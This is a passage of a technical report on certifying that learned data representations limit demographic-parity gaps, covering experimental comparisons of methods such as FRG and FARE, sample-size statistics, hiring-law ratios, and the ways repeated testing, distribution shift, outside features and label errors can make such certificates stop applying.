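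The researchers split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. FRG set aside a tenth of its training records for its final test. The permitted gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult and Health and from 0.16 to 0.48 on Income, always with δ = 0.10. For each permitted gap, the researchers trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets. They then built models to predict the target (income or the Charlson index) and adversarial models to predict the sensitive attribute. On Health, they added a transfer task of predicting whether a patient was over 50, a label no method had seen in training.

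FRG stayed within the permitted gap in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs on every dataset. The other methods did less well, apart from FARE:

| Method | How it limits the gap | Target task | Adversarial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRG | Test on held-out data | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| FARE | Finitely many values | Within the limit | Within the limit |
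| ICVAE | Penalty on mutual information | Within the limit on Adult and Health | More violations |
| LMIFR | Constraint on mutual information | Frequent violations | More violations |
| FCRL | Contrastive estimate of mutual information | Frequent violations | More violations |
| LAFTR | Adversary trained with the encoder | Frequent violations | More violations |
| CFAIR | Balanced error rates | Frequent violations | More violations |

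"Within the limit" means that the gap did not exceed the limit in at least about 90% of runs. Violations were more common when the permitted gap was small. Representations from LMIFR, ICVAE and LAFTR exceeded the limit more often when used to predict age (the transfer task) than illness (the target task).

Among the methods that reliably stayed within the limit, FRG tended to have the highest AUC, particularly when the permitted gap was small. FCRL, LMIFR and CFAIR offered a better trade-off than FRG between AUC and the measured gap on the Health target task, as did CFAIR on Income, but they often exceeded the limit when the task was to predict the sensitive attribute.

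### Passing on validation data and failing on test data

LMIFR, LAFTR, FCRL and CFAIR could all stay within the permitted gap on the validation data, but they often exceeded it on the test data for the same task. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and add that even measuring the gap on a separate validation set can underestimate it.

The rule for choosing settings probably contributed. It gave priority to settings that met the limit on the validation data and broke ties by highest AUC. Like FRG's search, this rule favors encoders close to the limit. A model whose true gap equals the limit will exceed it on about half of all test sets, even without overfitting. A careful producer using LAFTR would leave a margin, for example by tuning it to a gap of 0.05 when the limit is 0.08.

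The producer could also run FRG's final test on encoders trained with any of these methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence for testing encoders on held-out data and withholding those that fail than for FRG's training method.

Luo and colleagues criticize FARE's certificates as loose. The certificates were often several times larger than the desired limit, although the measured gaps stayed within it. FARE also produced only one to three different results per dataset, so it gave the same certificate for several limits. The researchers suggest that the representation can express less because it has finitely many values.

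The criticism is valid for a user who needs a small certified gap, but FRG's bounds are smaller partly because they cover only one trained adversary. Applying FRG's test to a FARE representation would also give a smaller number than FARE's certificate.

### What can 20 runs show?

A violation rate of at most 10% in 20 runs means at most two violations. Even a perfect record leaves considerable doubt. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no violations is (1 − p)²⁰. This equals 5% when p is 13.9%, so 20 clean runs rule out only higher rates than that at 95% confidence. The table gives the same limit for other results:

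| Runs | Violations | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 46 | 1 | 9.9% |

An experimenter needs at least 29 clean runs to show that the violation rate is below 10%, and at least 299 to show that it is below 1%. A procedure with a true violation rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of producing 29 clean runs, so the experimenter would need roughly 240 runs for a 90% chance of showing that its rate is below 10%.

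FRG's results are stronger taken together. It had at most two violations in 20 runs for each of 13 combinations of dataset and permitted gap, which would almost never happen if the true violation rate were 20% in all of them and the runs were independent. But the runs are not independent, because their training data overlap. Each Adult training set contains about 24,600 of the 41,000 records, so any two share at least 8,200, and an unusual group of records can affect many runs at once. A low average violation rate also doesn't show that the rate is below 10% at the strictest limits, where violations are most likely.

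Measured gaps also include some sampling error from the test sets. The Adult test set has about 8,200 people, of whom about 2,700 are women, so a measured gap has a standard error of up to 0.012. If the limit is 0.04, a model with a true gap of 0.05 could appear to comply about one time in five.

More runs would help, and FARE is fast enough that an experimenter could train it 1,000 times on the California data in under an hour. Artificial populations would be even better, because the experimenter could draw as many independent samples as needed and would know the true worst-case gap.

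A proof covers every population that satisfies its assumptions, while experiments cover only the populations and models that someone tried, however many runs there are. But a proof can't show that its assumptions are true or that the software is correct, so experiments are useful for checking both. FRG depends on experiments more than FARE does, because FRG's proof assumes an optimal adversary.

### Legal rules use measured ratios

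Existing hiring rules concern what a particular tool or procedure did. Luo and colleagues mention two that compare groups. New York City's Local Law 144, as adopted in 2021, requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. The audits report each group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The law set no minimum for this ratio, but the US four-fifths rule generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

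These ratios have the same sampling problem as measured gaps. If an employer selects 60 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.83, which is above the threshold, but an approximate 90% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.13.

The four-fifths rule may not remain in its present form, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain it. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review.

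In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on unequal effects alone (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office reads the law as prohibiting only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The law firm Seyfarth reported that the EEOC's chair cited this opinion and expected the commission to address the issues in a future proposal.

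Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act. According to its 2026 regulatory plan, the EEOC can issue binding regulations under the act's employment provisions only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The agency also says the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that the act's provisions on unequal effects still protect workers from unfair AI hiring screens. Selection ratios may therefore still matter for employers, although 0.80 is not a settled legal standard.

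### A small certified gap can allow a very unequal ratio

A certificate for the demographic-parity gap limits a difference, and a small difference can be a large ratio when selection rates are low. A certified gap of 0.05 allows an employer to select 6% of men and 1% of women, a ratio of 0.17. In general, if the higher rate is r, a gap of at most ε guarantees only that

ratio ≥ 1 − ε/r

To guarantee a ratio of 0.80, ε must be at most one fifth of the higher selection rate. The last column of the table gives the number of people needed in each group to certify that gap for one fixed model, using Hoeffding's inequality on separate groups at δ = 0.10 and assuming a measured gap of zero:

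| Higher selection rate | Lowest ratio at a gap of 0.05 | Gap needed for a ratio of 0.80 | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.12 | 210 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 7,500 |
| 6% | 0.17 | 0.012 | 20,800 |

A ratio of 0.80 doesn't guarantee a small gap either. Selecting everyone in one group and 80% of the other satisfies the four-fifths rule with a gap of 0.20.

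The data producer doesn't know how selective future models will be, so it may want to bound the ratio for all of them. The worst possible ratio depends on the most unbalanced value of the representation, because a consumer can select everyone with that value and no one else. In the earlier example with three cells, the largest measured gap was 0.08. But cell C contained 16% of the men and 24% of the women, so a model that selected everyone in cell C and no one else would have a ratio of 0.67.

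FARE's intervals for the cells can certify a ratio as well. In that example, women make up at most 63.4% of cell C, and each sex makes up at least 49.4% of all applicants. The ratio for cell C is therefore at least

(0.366 / 0.634) × (0.494 / 0.506) ≈ 0.56

The bounds for the other two cells are higher, and combining cells can't produce a lower ratio than the worst single cell. The producer can therefore state with 91% confidence that no model built on this representation has a ratio below 0.56. This bound is well below 0.80, so an employer using the representation would still have to check the selection ratio of each model.

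## What can make a valid certificate stop applying?

A certificate covers one encoder, tested once on one population, for models that receive only the representation. It also assumes one fairness criterion and one set of group labels. If any of these conditions no longer holds, the certificate stops applying, even if the lender's office computed the bound correctly.

### Testing until something passes

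Suppose the office trains ten encoders, each with a worst-case gap just above the permitted 0.10. It tests each one on a separate held-out sample at δ = 0.10. If every test has the full 10% chance of passing an unfair encoder, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Fresh data does not prevent this, because the office still has ten chances to make an error even though each test is valid on its own. The 65% figure is the worst case for ten independent tests. FRG's test passes such an encoder only about 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%.

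The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of planned tests. If δ is 0.10 and ten tests are planned, each test has an error probability of 0.01, the total is at most 0.10, and Hoeffding's margin grows by only a third. An office that doesn't know how many tests it will need can set the error probability at δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on, because these amounts never add up to more than δ. The tenth test then has an error probability of about 0.0001 and a margin 1.8 times as wide as that of a single test at δ.

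Dividing δ also works when the office reuses the same held-out records, but only if it stops testing once an encoder passes and learns nothing from a failed test except that the encoder failed. If it sees that the bound was 0.12, or looks at which applicants' records made the encoder fail, it can fit the next encoder to the held-out records, so it needs new records for the next test.

### Checking one model continuously

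An office may also want to test a single model repeatedly as records arrive. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapt the betting game behind the intervals described earlier to this purpose. An imaginary skeptic bets that a deployed model is unfair. For each new pair of one man and one woman, let D be his prediction minus hers. To test whether the gap exceeds ε, the skeptic splits the money between two games, which multiply it by

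1 + λ(D − ε)  and  1 + λ(−D − ε)

where λ is again the stake. If the true gap is at most ε, neither game is profitable on average. The chance that either ever multiplies its money by 2/α is then at most α, so the auditor can check after every pair and raise an alarm as soon as it happens.

Detection takes longer when the gap is close to the limit. With ε = 0.10, α = 0.10, approval rates near one half and the best constant stake, a model with a gap of 0.20 would trigger the alarm after about 300 pairs on average, and a model with a gap of 0.15 after about 1,200.

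Chugg and colleagues compared the basic version of their betting test, which allows no gap, with permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Permutation tests shuffle the group labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. Repeating them on each new batch without a correction raised the false alarm rate far above the intended level. Halving the error probability for each successive batch fixed this when the data did not change over time, but usually made detection slower than with the betting test.

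This method limits false alarms, but a certificate has to limit false passes, and a model may have triggered no alarm only because it has too few records. To certify a fixed adversary sequentially, the office would reverse the bets, multiplying the money in one game by 1 + λ(ε − D) and in the other by 1 + λ(ε + D), with λ between 0 and 1. It would certify that the gap is at most ε once both games have each reached 1/δ times their starting amount. If the true gap is above ε, one game loses money on average, so its chance of ever reaching that amount is at most δ.

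The office can therefore keep adding records until the evidence is sufficient, without choosing the sample size in advance. A replacement encoder still needs new games and its own share of δ. As with FRG, the result covers only the adversary that the office tested.

### Tuning on the held-out set

Choosing settings on the held-out set is a form of repeated testing. If the office tries 20 combinations of step size and training length and keeps the one whose encoder passes, it has tested 20 encoders, though the final report may mention only one.

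Luo and colleagues tuned FRG using the results of fairness tests, but only tests on additional datasets they created for tuning. Tuning and testing are fully separate only if those datasets and the final ones contain different people. Random draws from the same Adult records would overlap, so some people who influenced the settings could reappear in the final tests.

An office with one dataset can divide it into three parts. With 50,000 applicants, it could train on 40,000, compare settings on 5,000, and run the final test once on the last 5,000. This leaves less data for training, but the office can tune as much as it likes without weakening the final test.

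### Selected applicants and other regions

The worst-case gap depends on how men and women are each distributed over the values of Z in the population the office sampled. A team that applies its model to only some of those applicants changes both distributions.

A certificate that covers all applicants may not hold for a decision made only among those already shortlisted. The four-value encoder from earlier has a worst-case gap of 0.20. Suppose a team shortlists everyone with z₁ or z₄, which selects 50% of men and 50% of women, and then approves the shortlisted applicants with z₁. Of those on the shortlist, 80% of men and 50% of women have z₁, so the second decision has a gap of 0.30, which exceeds the bound. Measured over all applicants, the two decisions together approve 40% of men and 25% of women, a gap of 0.15, which is within the bound.

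The gap can be much larger in another population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation guarantees demographic parity in every population, unless the only possible models treat everyone alike. If a model approves some people and rejects others, it must treat some man and some woman differently. In a population where all the men resemble him and all the women resemble her, the gap is 1. This result is consistent with the certificates described so far, because their producers have a sample from the population in question.

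Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that has 10,000 training records from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local branch has 80 and 37 applicants. Demographic parity compares rates within groups, so the worst-case gap stays the same despite the change in ratio if the men and the women at the branch each resemble those in the training data. But with so few applicants, the measured gap would exceed 0.10 by chance about 30% of the time, assuming approval rates near one half and no true gap.

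If the office can put an upper limit on how much the population will change, it can adjust the bound. Suppose each group's distribution over Z moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.02. The worst-case gap can then grow by at most 0.04, so a certified gap of at most 0.06 becomes a guarantee of at most 0.10. For a single model, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits for the case where the features change but their relation to the outcome doesn't. A group's approval rate is potentially most sensitive when it is near one half, because the group then has many approved and many rejected people whose shares can change.

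Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE under a mild shift by training it on California census data from 2015 and comparing its results on test data from 2015 and 2016. In another experiment, they removed up to 10% of the feature values from new records and filled them in with averages or the most common value. They report some degradation in both cases and leave a fuller study to later work. A one-year shift within the same state is weak evidence of how FARE would perform for a lender expanding into another country.

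The surest remedy is to certify the encoder again on held-out records from the new population. The encoder can stay the same, and the office needs only the new applicants' features and sex, so it does not have to wait to see who repays a loan. By contrast, to certify delayed effects, Weber and colleagues need outcomes measured long after each decision, and they warn that the world may have changed by the time such data is available.

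### Planning for a known shift

Sometimes the office needs a guarantee before it has any records from the new population. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms, called Shifty, that can provide one for a single classifier. They assume that the proportions of known subgroups may change but the mix of people within each subgroup stays the same.

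Suppose one of the lender's models has these approval rates:

| Applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| City | 60% | 50% |
| Country | 40% | 45% |

If half of each sex lives in a city, the model approves 50% of men and 47.5% of women, a gap of 0.025. If the lender expands and 90% of each sex lives in a city, the rates become 58% and 49.5%, and the gap rises to 0.085.

Shifty predicts this by reweighting the old records, giving each city record a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each country record a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A confidence interval for the weighted averages then covers the new population. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so the 5,000 records here give about the same precision as 3,050 unweighted ones. If the office knows only that the city share will be between 50% and 90%, Shifty computes the upper bound for every share in that range and uses the largest.

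*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* tested Shifty and ordinary Seldonian algorithms on the Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute and a change in the proportions of men and women. With δ = 0.05, Shifty's failure rate after the shift was always below 5%, which means at most one failure in the 25 trials for each setting. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms were fair before the shift but often unfair after it. These results support Shifty's guarantee, but there were too few trials to measure its failure rate precisely.

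Later work supports Shifty's fairness result more than its accuracy claims. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments and found that Shifty reliably stayed fair, but could not confirm that it did so without losing accuracy. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with a method that adjusts the training data before fitting a new model. The newer method had smaller measured fairness gaps and similar or higher accuracy, even when Shifty was given the exact test distribution. However, that comparison measured average performance, and Shifty's main purpose is to limit the probability of an unfair result.

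To certify a representation in this way, the office would also have to reweight the adversary's training records, because the worst model for the old population may not be the worst for the new one. The guarantee fails if the people within a subgroup change, for example if the lender's new city applicants are much younger than its old ones.

### New labels and changing outcome rates

Changing only the prediction task doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the worst-case gap doesn't depend on outcome labels. For the same reason, the certificate still holds if the link between income and repayment weakens while the applicants' features stay the same.

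Luo and colleagues say that FRG can also account for "label shift". This is correct if the term means that only the labels change. But many researchers use it for a change in outcome rates in which the features of people with each outcome stay the same. Under that definition, if fewer women would repay, and women who would repay differ in income and job history from those who would default, the mix of features among female applicants changes too.

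*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyzes this kind of change for single classifiers. Suppose a model approves 80% of people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, regardless of sex. If 90% of men and 84% of women would repay, it approves 75% of men and 72% of women, a gap of 0.03. If the women's repayment rate falls to 70%, their approval rate falls to 65% and the gap rises to 0.10. The paper proves that, except in degenerate cases, no useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of outcome rates. It also shows how to estimate the new gap from unlabelled records and adjust the model's thresholds.

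### Outside features

The certificate covers every model that uses only Z. If a team adds a single feature from another source, its model can exceed the bound, even if that feature is unrelated to sex on its own.

Suppose Z has two values, a and b, and each goes to half of the men and half of the women. The worst-case gap is zero. A team then adds a column recording whether the applicant already has a savings account, which is true of half of each sex. The combinations are distributed as follows:

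| Z | Savings account | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 30% | 20% |
| a | No | 20% | 30% |
| b | Yes | 20% | 30% |
| b | No | 30% | 20% |

A model that approves the first and last rows accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 0.20, which is twice the permitted 0.10. A model using only Z or only the savings column could not have any gap.

The office can't solve this by keeping a list of harmless features. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for each notion of fair representation they study, some features make one set of features fairer when added to it and another less fair. A second representation of the same applicants is also an outside feature. If the office later releases a new certified encoder and a team combines its values with those from the old one, neither certificate covers the combination.

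The office could forbid teams from adding data, or it could certify Z and the new feature together. For a finite-valued encoder, certifying them together means counting each pair of their values as a separate cell, which loosens the bound. If a team has already built its final model, it is easier to test that model on held-out records with an ordinary confidence interval. This interval is valid whatever features the model uses, but it covers only that model.

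### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

A lender may care less about overall approval rates than about equal opportunity, which here compares approval rates only among men and women who would repay. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay.

A demographic-parity certificate does not guarantee equal opportunity or equalized odds. Suppose half of each sex has representation a and half has representation b, but all the men who would repay have a and all the women who would repay have b. The worst-case demographic-parity gap is zero, yet a model that approves everyone with a accepts all the men who would repay and none of the women who would.

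A test for equal opportunity uses only the records of people with a positive outcome. For equalized odds, Jovanović et al. and Luo et al. both run their usual procedures once for each outcome, with half of δ each. Jovanović et al. then average the two bounds, while Luo et al. take the larger, so bounds of 0.05 and 0.15 give 0.10 under the first definition and 0.15 under the second. A certificate therefore has to specify which definition of equalized odds it uses.

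Splitting the records by outcome also leaves less data for each test. Suppose the office has 2,500 men and 2,500 women, of whom 10% and 16% would not repay. The part of an equalized-odds test that compares people who would not repay then has only 250 men and 400 women. At δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's margin for one adversary is about 0.11, so the test can't certify a gap of 0.10 or less even if the measured gap is zero. The lender also observes repayment only for people who received loans. Unless it can correct for that selection, the certificate covers only past borrowers, not all applicants.

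Under these criteria, a certificate applies only to the task whose labels the office used. Suppose a representation lets a model identify exactly who will repay a loan, so the model has no equalized-odds gap for repayment. Another team then uses the same model to predict who would use a higher credit limit. If 95% of the men who would use it repay their loans, compared with 80% of the women, the model has an equal-opportunity gap of 0.15 on the second task. A certificate covering every model that uses this representation would therefore need a bound of at least 0.15 for that task.

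Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and allow accurate predictions for both, unless the groups have equal success rates in both tasks. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows, more optimistically, that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group criteria when the groups' outcome rates are equal, and approximately satisfy them when the rates differ, with some loss of predictive information. That may suit a producer who can accept moderate gaps, but the producer still needs outcome labels to measure them.

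### Wrong and missing group labels

Errors in the recorded sex of applicants usually make a representation look fairer. Suppose 5% of the people recorded as men are women, and 5% of those recorded as women are men. If the errors are unrelated to Z, each group's measured approval rate moves toward the other's, and

measured gap = (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × true gap

This applies to every model, so a certificate of 0.10 for the recorded groups guarantees only 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11, for the real ones. If the office has reliable upper limits on the two error rates, it can correct the certificate with the same division.

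The correction can be much larger if the errors depend on the applicants' features. With groups of equal size and the same 5% error rates, each recorded group's distribution can differ from the true one by up to 0.05, so the certificate of 0.10 guarantees only 0.20. An office that guesses sex from first names is likely to make errors of this kind, because names also vary with age and national origin.

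Missing labels cause a similar problem. If 20% of men and 20% of women decline to state their sex and the office drops their records, the certificate covers only those who answered. If the office assumes nothing about the others, a bound of 0.10 rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28 for all applicants. The office can lower this bound by following up with a random sample of those who did not answer.

### Groups within groups

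A certificate for sex gives little protection to small groups of women or men. Suppose women over 60 make up 8% of female applicants. If a model rejects all of them and approves everyone else, it approves all the men and 92% of the women. The gap between those rates is 0.08, within the permitted 0.10. A separate certificate for age would not necessarily rule this out, because the model still approves all the older men.

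The office can treat each combination of sex and age as its own group and divide δ among the comparisons. But only about 200 of the 2,500 women in the held-out data would be over 60. Comparing those 200 with 2,500 men gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.09 at δ = 0.10, and dividing δ would widen it.

If a combination does not appear in the held-out data, the office has no evidence about how the encoder treats it, so the only valid bound is 1. Its absence from 5,000 records suggests that it makes up less than about 0.06% of the sampled population, but it may be common in another region. The office can collect extra records from such groups. These records don't bias the comparison if they are a random sample of each group, because demographic parity compares rates within groups. The certificate based on noise alone needs no such records, but the noise makes the representation nearly useless.
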